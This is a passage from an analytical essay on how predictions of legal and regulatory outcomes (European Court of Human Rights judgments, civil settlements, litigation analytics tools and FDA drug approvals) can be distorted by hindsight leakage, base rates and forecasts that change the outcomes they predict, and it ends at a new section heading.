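Even categorisation gets harder when a model must classify judgments newer than those it was trained on. In 2020, Medvedeva and colleagues covered nine articles of the Convention and got 75% right on average with all years mixed together, so a model could be trained on a judgment from 2016 and tested on one from 2009. For the three articles with the most cases, they also trained models only on older judgments and tested them on newer ones. Average accuracy fell from 77% to between 58% and 68%, and it fell further as the gap between the two periods grew.

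The smaller training set explains at most part of the drop, because models trained on a mixed-year sample of the same reduced size scored almost as well as those trained on the full one. It may explain some of the loss at the longest gap, where the models were trained on cases up to 2005 and tested on cases from 2016 and 2017, and where the training set for Article 3 shrank from 356 cases to 112. The test groups were also small. One had only 52 cases, so chance could move the score by more than ten points either way.

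Steging and colleagues found a milder effect in cases about fair trials. For each year from 1979 to 2022, they compared models trained on earlier cases with models trained on the same number of cases from any period. Three of the four types of model did better with cases from any period, but the difference was much smaller for the years since 2000. Models trained on the previous five years of cases also did about as well as models trained on the previous 35, which suggests that the Court's approach to fair trials has been relatively stable.

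No applicant or judge could have reacted to the models in the 2020 study, because the researchers built them after the Court had decided the cases. The loss of accuracy must have other causes, such as new kinds of dispute. For example, Article 8 protects correspondence, which forty years ago mostly meant letters.

Medvedeva and colleagues also trained a model on only the surnames of the judges in each case, and it was right 65% of the time on average. They concluded that the choice of judges influences the decision "to a large extent", which seems too strong. The judge from the accused state always sits on the panel, so the surnames can indicate which country is defending itself, and because judges come and go, they can also indicate the date. Either could help the model even if every judge would have ruled the same way. The model was also trained only on how each panel ruled, so it could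 not be used to work out how any one judge had voted, which is the usual aim of the judge profiling that France has banned.

### Forecasting from communicated cases

The Court publishes one kind of document early enough for a real forecast. When it wants a government to answer an application, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. These applications, called *communicated cases*, make up about 15–20% of the total. In a Hungarian case from 2014, the Court asked whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. It often publishes the summaries years before it rules.

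Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) presented *JURI SAYS*, a website that uses the summaries to forecast pending cases and later shows each forecast beside the Court's decision. The team later reported an accuracy of about 70% in one paper and 75% in another.

Communicated cases also let researchers test the assumption behind the 2016 study. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, took one set of cases and trained models on either the facts in the final judgment or the earlier summary. The best model, a version of the language model BERT, had an F1 score of 0.92 with the judgments and 0.64 with the summaries. F1 scores have a maximum of 1 and are lowered by both false alarms and missed violations. In 2020 Medvedeva's team had defended the use of the facts section by arguing that the facts stay the same once the Court accepts an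 application. Their 2021 experiment is good evidence that the facts in the judgment and the earlier summary are not interchangeable.

Some of that gap may arise because the summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and whatever the Court's investigation found. A lawyer who knew all of that shortly before the ruling might forecast better than 0.64 without any leakage.

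Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, then checked how common the problem was. They reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions, at least 27 of them about the European Court. Only 12 papers, about 7%, used data suitable for forecasting. Another three may have done so, but their data were private. The 12 reported accuracy between 56% and 79%, and among those that forecast from text, only JURI SAYS got above 70%. Many of the other papers reported more than 90%, including one on the European Court at 98%.

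These scores come from different courts with different mixes of cases, so the difference between the two groups only roughly indicates how much leakage inflates accuracy. The 2021 comparison is better evidence because it used identical cases. Today's language models may well forecast better than anything in the review, but the Court's own account of the facts is still not available any sooner.

### Patterns in the case law

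Pasquale and Cashwell doubted that researchers could learn anything useful about law from word counts, even in hindsight. They noticed that the words "son", "result" and "russian" were prominent in the topic that best predicted violations of Article 8. A court that used the model to decide which applications to hear first might favour complaints about sons over complaints about daughters. They also argued that with enough data about irrelevant details, such as the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, a researcher could find one that "predicted" decisions just as well.

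The point about sons and daughters is good. The shirt button example is less convincing, because Aletras and colleagues tested the model on cases it had not trained on, where a coincidence in the training data would usually no longer help it predict outcomes. But such a test doesn't protect against leakage, because the Court wrote those judgments with hindsight too.

The strongest reply to the critics is that a model can reveal patterns in case law without forecasting anything. Aletras and colleagues gave their model no legal rules, yet several of its topics matched what lawyers already knew about the Court. Complaints that a long prison sentence was inhuman usually failed, as did challenges to a state's social policy. Complaints that a state had not enforced its own courts' judgments tended to succeed. For someone studying thousands of judgments, the Court's wording is the right thing to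 analyse, and a case the model gets wrong may be worth a closer look.

The reply doesn't resolve the problems with Aletras and colleagues' larger suggestion, that judges respond more to facts than to legal argument. They based it on the circumstances section predicting results better than the legal section, with 76% accuracy against 62%. But the judges wrote both sections, and by the researchers' count about 360 of the 584 judgments had no separate legal section. Cases with an obvious legal answer may also never reach judgment, which would make legal argument look less important than it is.

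### What an applicant could do with these models

Someone considering applying to the Court has a complaint, some evidence and the rulings of national courts, often in a language other than English. A model that needs the Court's finished account of the facts can't be used at that point. It can't help the applicant decide what to add or whether to apply, so it can't affect the outcome in that way. Its score measures how well it sorts old judgments and doesn't show how well it would perform on a new application.

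People may use such a model anyway. Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic website that predicts outcomes for claims users enter in Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes. Its developers neither trained nor tested it on such claims. Nobody knows how accurate these predictions are, but they could influence what people file. A user might also try to raise the forecast by borrowing phrases associated with success in old judgments. But the judges chose those phrases after deciding the case, so there is little reason to think they would persuade a judge who has not yet decided.

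Aletras and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that the Court might also one day use a model to hear likely violations first, which could shorten delays and encourage people put off by the wait. If it did, the next few years of judgments would come mostly from applications with a high predicted chance of violation, and a forecaster who refitted the model to those judgments would learn very little about the applications still waiting.

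Timing also limits what a genuine forecast can change. In *Tomorrow's Decisions Today*, Medvedeva experimented with press releases that the Court issues in the week before it tries some cases, when an applicant can do little with a forecast. JURI SAYS publishes its forecasts much earlier, too late to improve the original application but early enough for the applicant to settle with the government, a use that Medvedeva and McBride mention. The legal research project COHUBICOL warns that lawyers who rely on such forecasts may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits. A government that expects to lose also has a reason to settle, and settled cases would drop out of JURI SAYS's accuracy record, as they did from the FantasySCOTUS study.

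## Civil lawsuits that settle because of a forecast

In most civil lawsuits one party sues another for money, and they can settle at any point by agreeing on a payment. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) puts the settlement rate in the United States at about two-thirds. Each side decides what to offer or accept largely by guessing what a court would do, so a forecast that changes those guesses can determine whether a court rules.

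### What lawyers, insurers and funders can buy

Lex Machina, a company owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, estimates how likely a judge is to grant a given kind of motion in a given type of case. Blue J, which grew out of academic research in Canada, forecasts the outcomes of tax disputes. Alexander (2023) describes both in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, and notes that much of what the large legal publishers sell only shows how a judge has ruled in the past. Lawyers using those products have to make the forecast themselves, by deciding whether the new case is like the old ones.

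Insurers have priced claims with software since the 1990s. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, describes Colossus, a program that most large American property and casualty insurers have used to value injury claims. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, enters details of the injury and treatment, whether fault is clear, and the name of the claimant's lawyer. Colossus turns these into a point score and then into a range of settlement figures that reflects the insurer's policies. Some insurers don't let adjusters go outside the range without a supervisor's approval. Walmart has worked with a law firm and a technology company on software that reportedly predicts the outcome and cost of employment disputes and slip-and-fall claims.

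Litigation funders, which pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, are another market. Axios reported that at least 44 of them committed more than $3.2 billion to American lawsuits in 2022. A defense lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) said that plaintiffs' law firms now use AI to pick the cases most likely to produce a very large jury award.

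### Checking a vendor's accuracy claim

Pre/Dicta's chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, told Axios in 2023 that its software predicted judges' rulings with 86% accuracy, and with 81% accuracy for newly appointed judges, without using the law or the facts of each case. These are the company's own figures. Rabinowitz said the software left out the law because judges write opinions in fewer than 2% of cases, so there is usually no reasoning to analyse.

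The 86% is hard to interpret without a base rate. The same article gave one for lawsuits against corporations, which judges dismissed 58% or 59% of the time, depending on which party's president had appointed them. Always guessing "dismissed" in those lawsuits would be right almost 60% of the time, so 86% would be a big improvement. But judges grant some routine requests, such as requests for more time, almost automatically. For those, always guessing "granted" could be right more than 86% of the time.

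An outsider checking the figure would need a random sample of pending motions, with forecasts recorded before the judge ruled. The sample should include motions that were withdrawn or settled before a ruling. The outsider would then compare the forecasts' accuracy for each type of motion with that type's base rate. Probabilities would be more useful than yes-or-no forecasts because they would allow a test of calibration. It would also help to know how accurately local lawyers predict rulings. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge, told Axios that most people who know a court well can probably already predict its rulings well over half the time.

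The court records behind such products are also less reliable than they seem. Alexander cites a study that used several legal research products to count the opinions one Texas judge had issued on motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) in patent cases. The counts ranged from nine to 32.

Some predictors stop working once clients rely on them. A tool may show that a lawyer's clients usually win, but as Alexander points out, the lawyer may simply be good at turning away weak cases. A client with a weak case who persuades that lawyer to take it shouldn't expect the same chance of winning.

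### Priest and Klein's model

The standard theory of which disputes reach trial comes from *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984). It places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. In a road accident, for instance, the less carefully the defendant drove, the further along the line the case lies. The plaintiff wins if the case lies beyond a certain point and loses otherwise, so a court that knew all the facts would have no doubt about the result.

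The parties do have doubts, because each of them misjudges where on the line the case lies. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread. From its own estimate, each side works out the plaintiff's chance of winning, which is $P_p$ in the plaintiff's view and $P_d$ in the defendant's. Let $J$ be the amount at stake, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of a trial and $S$ their combined cost of settling. The dispute goes to trial if

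$$P_p-P_d>\frac{C-S}{J}.$$

In other words, the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the money they would save by settling.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and a trial would cost each side $20,000 and a settlement $5,000. The parties then go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points.

- **A close case.** The plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the dividing point, which means a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower on the line, which means a 16% chance. The plaintiff won't accept less than $35,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $31,000, so they go to trial.
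- **A strong case.** Both sides think the defendant was clearly careless, and their estimates again lie one standard deviation apart. This time the chances are 99.9% and 97.7%. Any payment between about $85,000 and $113,000 suits them both, so they settle.

The parties disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but the disagreement only matters near the dividing point. Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial, so the disputes that courts decide are not representative of all disputes.

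The model's best-known prediction is that as the parties get better at judging their cases, the share of trials that plaintiffs win gets close to 50%, whether the law is generous to plaintiffs or harsh. This is because only disputes very close to the dividing point still go to trial, and about as many fall on one side of it as on the other.

The 50% prediction holds only if the parties forecast the outcome very accurately, settle whenever some payment would suit them both, and have equal amounts at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may lose a reputation as well as the damages, and so will pay extra to settle cases the plaintiff seems likely to win. Plaintiffs then lose most of the cases that go to trial. Priest and Klein supported the prediction with simulations and a graphical argument. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, later proved that it holds in the limit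 as the parties' errors shrink towards zero.

A forecasting tool that both sides trusted would shrink those errors. Under the model, there would then be fewer trials, and the remaining ones would be harder to predict. If both sides saw the same forecast and believed it completely, $P_p$ would equal $P_d$, and they would settle even a case that the plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, for roughly half the damages. Most trials would be over disputes in which one side distrusted the forecast or wanted something that a settlement could not provide, such as a precedent.

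### What the tests found

The broad claim that tried cases differ from settled ones has held up well. Klerman and Lee think the best test is a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello, who had experts review the files of both settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. In the thirteenth century, judges stopped honoring settlements of private criminal prosecutions and sent the settled cases to a jury anyway. A study of this change found that the verdicts in settled cases were very different from those in unsettled ones. The main exception is a study of injury cases in New York City, co-written by Klerman and Lee, which found that settlements were worth almost exactly as much as the average trial.

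The 50% prediction has done worse. Most studies of win rates alone found rates other than 50%, although few could check whether the stakes were equal. Waldfogel's 1995 study gave the prediction some support, since plaintiffs won close to half the time in types of case where trials were rare, and win rates varied widely where trials were common. In Siegelman and Waldfogel's *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), which used separate evidence on stakes and uncertainty, the model fitted four of six types of case.

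Priest and Klein expected win rates near 50% partly because they overestimated how often lawsuits settle. Only about 1% of American cases reached trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many lawsuits by ruling on motions. Outside the United States, the settlement rate is often 20% or lower. When so many cases don't settle, the parties' estimates can't be as accurate as the 50% prediction requires.

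Other models assume that one side knows the strength of the case and the other does not. Using such a model, Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that plaintiffs could win any percentage of trials. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's claim that win rates contain no information about the law or the quality of cases. In recessions, for example, people who lose their jobs bring weaker discrimination claims because they can't easily find other work, and the plaintiffs' win rate at trial falls. A forecasting tool that changed which disputes reached trial might therefore affect win rates, though its effect would be hard to separate from other influences.

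### How settlement changes a forecaster's score

A simple example shows how settlement can affect a forecaster's record. Suppose plaintiffs' true chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a forecaster knows each chance exactly but not who will win. If every case goes to trial and the forecaster always picks the likelier winner, the picks are right 75% of the time, because the likelier winner's chance averages 75%.

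Now suppose every case outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7 settles. In each remaining trial, the likelier winner has a 50% to 70% chance of winning, so the same forecaster is right only 60% of the time. Accuracy falls because the easy cases have settled, even though the forecasts are as good as before.

The table adds a third situation, in which a defendant settles every claim that the plaintiff would probably win.

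| Cases that go to trial | Plaintiffs win | Perfect forecaster is right | Best constant guess is right | Forecaster's Brier score | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Chances from 0.3 to 0.7 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| Chances below 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.167 | 0.188 |

In the third row the forecaster is still right 75% of the time, but always guessing that the defendant will win is now equally accurate. A vendor could report a steady 75% for years while its advantage over always guessing the same outcome disappeared.

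The example considerably simplifies Priest and Klein's model, in which the true outcome is certain and only the parties are unsure of it. The parties settle when their estimates are close together, whether or not the case is near 50%. Some close cases therefore settle, and some lopsided ones go to trial because one side has badly misjudged its chances. The example's cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are also arbitrary.

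### When only one side has the forecast

The third row is close to what Engstrom expects from large companies. A company that faces thousands of similar claims has confidential records of what it paid to settle earlier ones, and an individual plaintiff has nothing comparable. With good forecasts, the company can settle quickly with plaintiffs who have strong claims and skilled lawyers, and fight the rest to a judgment. Engstrom calls this the "litigation of losers". The published record then consists mostly of weak claims, which may lower damages and produce precedents that favor defendants. That record would also mislead any forecaster who learned from it and then scored a typical new claim.

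Plaintiffs' win rate in federal civil cases has fallen, which is consistent with this argument. They won 70% of the cases decided in 1985 and have won 40% or less in recent decades. But the rate was already low before most of today's prediction tools existed. Engstrom offers several other explanations, including court rulings that made lawsuits easier to dismiss and a change in the mix of cases.

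Colossus comes closer to direct evidence that software has changed settlements. Insurers that adopted it reportedly settle car accident claims for about 20% less than before, though other changes in those years could explain part of the drop. Better forecasts are only one possible reason for the rest. Critics allege that some insurers left large verdicts and settlements out of the data, or cut every valuation by 10–20%. If so, the software was a way of making low offers look objective. Claimants who can't afford to sue may accept such offers anyway, and if the insurer adds those settlements to its database, the low valuations will seem accurate, making the forecast of what claims are worth self-fulfilling.

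### Moving a case to a better court

A forecast can also affect which court hears a case. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (2021), Engstrom and Gelbach imagine that judges in court A dismiss 60% of injury claims when defendants ask them to, and judges in court B only 20%. Defendants who learn this will try to move their cases from B to A.

Suppose each court has 100 such cases and all of B's move to A. If A's judges are simply stricter, they will dismiss about 60% of the new cases too. If B's rate was low because plaintiffs there had stronger claims, A's judges may dismiss only 20 of the 100 new cases, and their overall rate will fall to 40%. The past figures are the same either way, so a defendant can't use them to judge whether moving is worthwhile.

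The favored court may also become crowded and slow. Engstrom and Gelbach treat this as an example of the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns in past behavior can stop holding once people act on them. They accept that the process might reach an equilibrium in which forecasts are right partly because people follow them. The forecasting model would then be stable, in the terms of performative prediction.

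Judges might also react. Engstrom and Gelbach think the most likely response is a rule requiring a party that asks to move a case to disclose any use of a forecasting tool, and perhaps the tool's prediction. They think a ban like France's on profiling judges would be hard to enforce.

### Claims that never get a lawyer

Many American plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings, so they turn away people who seem likely to lose. Alexander worries that forecasting tools will make them turn away claims that are merely unusual, and illustrates this with *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case.

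Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins whom Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The relevant law referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided a case like hers. The court compared the case to earlier rulings about men who were not biological fathers and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and held that Elisa had to pay. Alexander expects a tool trained on past outcomes would have given Emily's claim a very low score. A lawyer who relied on the score would have turned down her case, and the court could not have made the new rule.

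If enough lawyers did this, courts would mostly hear the kinds of claim that had already succeeded. Alexander calls the result *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the law's outputs become its inputs. Judges in common law systems develop the law by deciding new kinds of dispute, which they can't do if those disputes don't reach court. Engstrom and Gelbach describe the same danger as "draining the law of its capacity to adapt to new developments". They add that the legal system could lose legitimacy if software settled questions that people expect to see argued in public, even if its predictions were perfectly accurate.

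The tool's mistakes would also take a long time to find. If it scores a good claim too low, no lawyer takes the case, so there is no ruling to correct the score. The data would only show the opposite mistake, when a lawyer takes a weak claim that the tool scored too high and loses.

Alexander doubted that software could make the chain of analogies that the court made in *Elisa B.* This objection has weakened since 2023, because language models now draw legal analogies easily. They could probably suggest the argument that won the case. Estimating that argument's chance of success is harder, because there are few examples of judges accepting an argument that nobody had made before.

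Lawyers were neglecting some kinds of claim before they had forecasting software. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims, which they thought were hard to win, to claims for unpaid wages. Some people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. The software might entrench that habit, or correct it if the data showed that the lawyers were too pessimistic.

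### Whether better forecasts could widen access

Alexander also gives the opposing argument. Lawyers with better forecasts would waste less money on cases they lose and could use safe cases to pay for risky ones. Software might also help them find neglected kinds of claim with less reliance on luck. Gregg Shavitz, an injury lawyer in Florida, discovered by accident that some of his clients had not received all their wages, and built one of the country's busiest practices in unpaid wage claims.

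How much this helps unusual claims depends on their cost and expected fee. Suppose a claim costs $40,000 to pursue and would earn the lawyer a $300,000 fee if it won. With a 20% chance of winning, the expected fee is $60,000, so the claim is profitable on average. A lawyer working alone might still refuse it, because four in five such claims would lose, but a large firm or litigation funder with dozens of them could take the risk. With a 5% chance, the expected fee is only $15,000, and spreading the risk doesn't make the claim profitable. A funder would therefore back a claim accurately scored at 20%, but not if its true chance were 20% and a forecast put it at 5%. Drug companies make a similar choice about which products to submit for approval.

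Some lawyers take cases for reasons other than profit. Alexander suggests that government agencies could also track the claims private lawyers abandon and bring those cases themselves. Alexander also proposes training the tools more heavily on novel claims that succeeded. That might help a case like Emily's, but it would inflate the scores of the many novel claims that deserve to fail.

People with little money who don't get a lawyer with forecasting software usually have no lawyer at all. A 2017 survey that Alexander cites found that low-income Americans got inadequate legal help, or none, for 86% of their civil legal problems. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that if software makes legal work cheaper, lawyers may start taking claims that no lawyer will take now. Cheaper legal work could also help landlords and debt collectors file more suits against low-income people.

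PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that generative AI was making it cheaper for plaintiffs' firms to build cases that previously weren't worth the expense. This fits the hopeful argument, but much of the saving comes from cheaper legal work in general, not from forecasts. The claim about how firms choose their cases is the opinion of a lawyer who defends insurers against them. It also concerns cases likely to produce enormous verdicts, which are not the ones Alexander fears lawyers will abandon.

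In 2023 Alexander knew of no empirical study of how forecasting tools affected lawyers' choice of clients, and called the tools' effect on unusual claims an open question. PYMNTS' report doesn't answer that question. Law firms could measure the effect by scoring everyone who asks for help, showing lawyers a random half of the scores, and comparing which people they accept with and without a visible score.

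## Drug approvals and the choice of what to submit

A drug company chooses which products to submit for approval much as a law firm chooses which claims to take. To sell a new drug in the United States, the company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it must first test the drug on people. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it on many more patients. The company then sends the FDA the trial results and details of how it will make the drug. The FDA either approves the application or sends a *complete response letter*, which explains why it can't approve the application in its current form.

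Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, followed more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. About 14% of drugs that start phase 1 win approval, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's account of the study, so someone who predicts that every new drug will fail is right about six times in seven. For cancer drugs the success rate was 3.4%, but it was 1.7% in 2012 and 8.3% in 2015, so a forecaster who relied on an old base rate could be badly wrong.

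### Ranking drugs by their chance of approval

The best-known statistical forecasts of drug approvals are in *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2017). The paper used data from 2003 to 2015 on several thousand drug-disease pairs, because a company may test one drug against several diseases. Each pair had more than 140 features. The most useful were the trials' results, status, length and enrollment speed, whether the drug was already approved for another disease, and the company's record with earlier drugs.

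Many of the records had gaps. Lo and colleagues filled each gap with an estimate based on the information they did have, a method known as *imputation*, and got better forecasts than they did by deleting incomplete records. Deletion is the simplest remedy, but companies choose what to report, so the complete records may not be typical. If companies reported more about the drugs that did well, for example, and a model was trained only on complete records, the training data would contain too high a share of successes.

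The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUC was 0.78 for drugs that had been through phase 2 and 0.81 for those that had been through phase 3.

Investors can't work out from an AUC alone how many of the drugs a model scores highly will succeed, because that also depends on the base rate. Suppose 115 of 1,000 drugs will win approval, and the model's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves with the same spread. With an AUC of 0.78, an investor who sets the cutoff low enough to include half of the successes will back about 58 of them and about 122 failures. Roughly a third of these picks succeed, almost three times the base rate, but most still lose money.

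*Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to improve on this model. The drug company Novartis gave data on 6,901 drug-disease pairs, 11.5% of which had succeeded, to more than 50 teams of its own staff. The teams trained their models on drugs whose outcomes were decided before 2016 and tested them on drugs with later outcomes. The two best models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, compared with 0.78 for a model built with the earlier method.

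Part of that improvement would be no use to a company. Drugs fail faster than they win approval, so nearly all the drugs in the test data with trials completed after 2018 were failures. Both winning teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials. Some features also reflected a company's decision to give up on a drug. One was the lack of an official generic name, because a company that has lost interest in a drug doesn't apply for one. This is hindsight leakage, because someone deciding whether to continue with the drug would not yet have that information. Trial status, one of the strongest features in the original study, may have the same problem if it shows that the company has stopped the trial.

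### Language models and trial results

Most of the recent work with language models predicts trial results. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a drug would do significantly better than its comparator, or whether a trial would meet a particular goal. They used only trials with no public results before a cutoff date, but it was hard to confirm that no results were public. They dropped one trial after a researcher eventually found a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results.

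They scored the forecasts by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on cases where the answer was yes and on cases where it was no. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, whatever the base rate. These are some of the scores on trials with no results before the end of August 2025:

| Forecaster | Did the drug beat its comparator? | Did the trial meet its goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50% | 50% |
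| Small neural network | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given similar past trials | 74% | 63% |

The small network, trained on features such as the trial's phase and size, was the best method on the second question. The language models did better than chance on both questions, but only slightly on the second.

On an earlier set of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% at predicting whether a trial met its goal. Wang and colleagues suspect leakage, because the model's training data ran past the cutoff for that set. But GPT-5, which they did not flag for leakage, also scored lower on the later set, falling from 78% to 58%, so the later questions may have been harder.

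*Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) reports weaker results on a different question, whether a company would complete a trial or stop it early. General-purpose models scored 50–55%, hardly better than chance. AI companies have since released much stronger models than those in either study, and these may forecast better.

### Forecasting the trial and forecasting the FDA

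A correct forecast of a trial's result can still lead to a wrong forecast of the FDA's decision. In November 2026 the FDA turned down a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics and, for the second time, a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy from Capricor Therapeutics. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, cites both as cases where a company met the main goal of its trial and still did not get approval. Summit said the FDA wanted statistically significant evidence that patients lived longer, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had shown this.

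The FDA also rejects applications for reasons unrelated to trial results. It published 14 rejection letters in July 2026. Only three raised clinical problems, and most were about product quality or factories, according to an analysis cited by PharmaVoice. The batch was small and not a random sample, but it suggests that people forecasting FDA decisions need to know about manufacturing as well as medicine.

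The approval models of Lo and colleagues don't isolate the FDA's decision either. For a drug to count as a success, its trials have to go well, the company has to apply and a regulator has to approve the drug. In the Novartis contest, registration and launch in any one country was enough, so the regulator didn't have to be the FDA. An AUC of 0.78 or 0.88 therefore doesn't measure how well a model would predict the FDA's decision on a submitted application.

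The base rate for predicting whether the FDA will approve an application can be very different from the base rate for predicting whether a new drug will succeed. Suppose companies start testing 100 drugs, drop 80 and submit 20, and the FDA approves 16. Those 16 are 80% of the applications but only 16% of the drugs tested. Always guessing "approved" is therefore right for 80% of applications, and always guessing "failed" is right for 84% of new drugs.

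### How a forecast can make a drug fail

Now suppose the companies buy a forecasting tool that gives low scores to five of the 20 drugs they planned to submit. They drop all five, although the FDA would have approved two of them.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs tested | 100 | 100 |
| Applications | 20 | 15 |
| Approvals | 16 | 14 |
| Approved share of applications | 80% | 93% |
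| Approved share of drugs tested | 16% | 14% |

The FDA now seems more lenient, although its standards are the same and patients have two fewer drugs. The companies have saved the cost of three applications that would have failed, and might spend the money on developing better drugs.

The tool's measured accuracy also rises when companies abandon drugs because of its forecasts. In the Novartis data, a drug counted as a failure if its company suspended or terminated it. By that rule all five drugs failed, so the tool was right about all of them. If the companies had ignored the tool, it would have been right about only three. Its forecasts for the other two were self-fulfilling. Unlike a settled lawsuit, an abandoned drug stays in the data as a failure, and a developer who refits the tool to those data will teach it to give similar drugs low scores.

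A high forecast could also be self-fulfilling if it attracts money for a larger or better trial. In MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019), Lo says that with better measures of risk "we hope to encourage greater investment".

Companies are interested in such forecasts. According to Siah and colleagues, they usually decide which drugs to fund by adjusting historical approval rates after discussion. Novartis designed its contest around the decision to pay for a phase 3 trial. Drug Discovery and Development reported that researchers at Tufts University had worked with another drug company on an index to predict which cancer drugs would win approval after phase 2. But none of these studies measured whether a forecast had changed which drugs a company funded or submitted. Measuring that would require comparing those drugs with similar ones for which the company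 had no forecast.

Forecasts might also affect how companies design trials. The winning team at Novartis found that drugs were more likely to succeed if their phase 2 trials had enrolled more patients than usual for the disease. A company that learned this might enroll more patients. Bigger trials give better evidence, but companies may also run them for drugs they already believe in. Some phase 2 programs were small only because the company gave up after the first trial. Enrolling more patients could therefore raise the forecast by more than it raised the drug's real chance of success, as buying books did for the family in Kehrenberg and colleagues' example.

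Drug companies also have a source of forecasts that most litigants lack, because they can meet FDA staff before applying and ask what evidence the agency will want. An unfavorable answer may lead a company to run another trial or drop the drug. A statistical forecast could prompt the company to ask for the meeting or change what it asks about, but these studies did not test that either. The effect would also be hard for outsiders to detect, because the company's decisions may depend mostly on the FDA's advice.

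### The published rejection letters

For a long time the FDA did not publish its rejection letters for drugs it had not approved, so outsiders mostly relied on what the companies told them. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found the releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons for rejection, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*. The databases behind the approval models draw partly on company press releases, so the data could show that a drug had failed but often not why.

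In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said drug developers had been "playing a guessing game" and that they and investors wanted predictability. The FDA also said companies kept making similar mistakes because they couldn't learn from one another's rejections.

The first batch of rejection letters was a poor sample for forecasting. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that it covered only drugs the FDA later approved, and that most of the letters were already public. A model trained on those letters alone would predict that every rejected drug is eventually approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) reported in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications in September and promised to release new letters promptly.

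The FDA has kept that promise only intermittently. It stopped releasing letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice, then posted 14 more on July 10 (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). The petition complained that companies had too little say in the process and that the FDA had left confidential details visible (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*, 2026). On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause, but by December 2 the FDA had posted the letters it sent to Summit and Capricor later in November.

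Publishing the letters might also make companies more guarded. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at a firm that advises companies, argued in June 2026 that publication breaks the FDA's own rules and may hinder the agency's discussions with companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. If it does hinder them, companies could lose some of the private advice that now helps them decide what to submit. Temkin gave no measurements to support her argument.

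There is little evidence yet about who uses the letters. Hobbs advises companies to study the two letters from November and to write their press releases assuming that investors will soon read the FDA's own words. Some companies probably do, but the advice isn't evidence that anyone has changed an application because of the letters. The approval models and trial forecasts described above did not use them.

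If companies do learn from the letters, the letters will become a worse guide to future decisions. Suppose a forecaster finds that the FDA often rejects drugs because of a certain fault in how companies test for impurities. Companies that read the same letters will fix the fault before they apply, making the forecast of rejection self-negating. A forecaster who kept using the old pattern would then predict too many rejections, even though the FDA's standard had not changed.

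Researchers could test this by counting how often the FDA rejects a new application for a fault it had already described in a published letter about a similar drug. If the letters help, such rejections should become less common. But companies spend years preparing an application, so many of the drugs the FDA has ruled on since July 2025 had probably finished most of their trials before the first letters came out. An early effect would be easier to find in manufacturing faults, because a company can often fix those without running another trial.

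## Patent applications drafted to reach a favourable examiner
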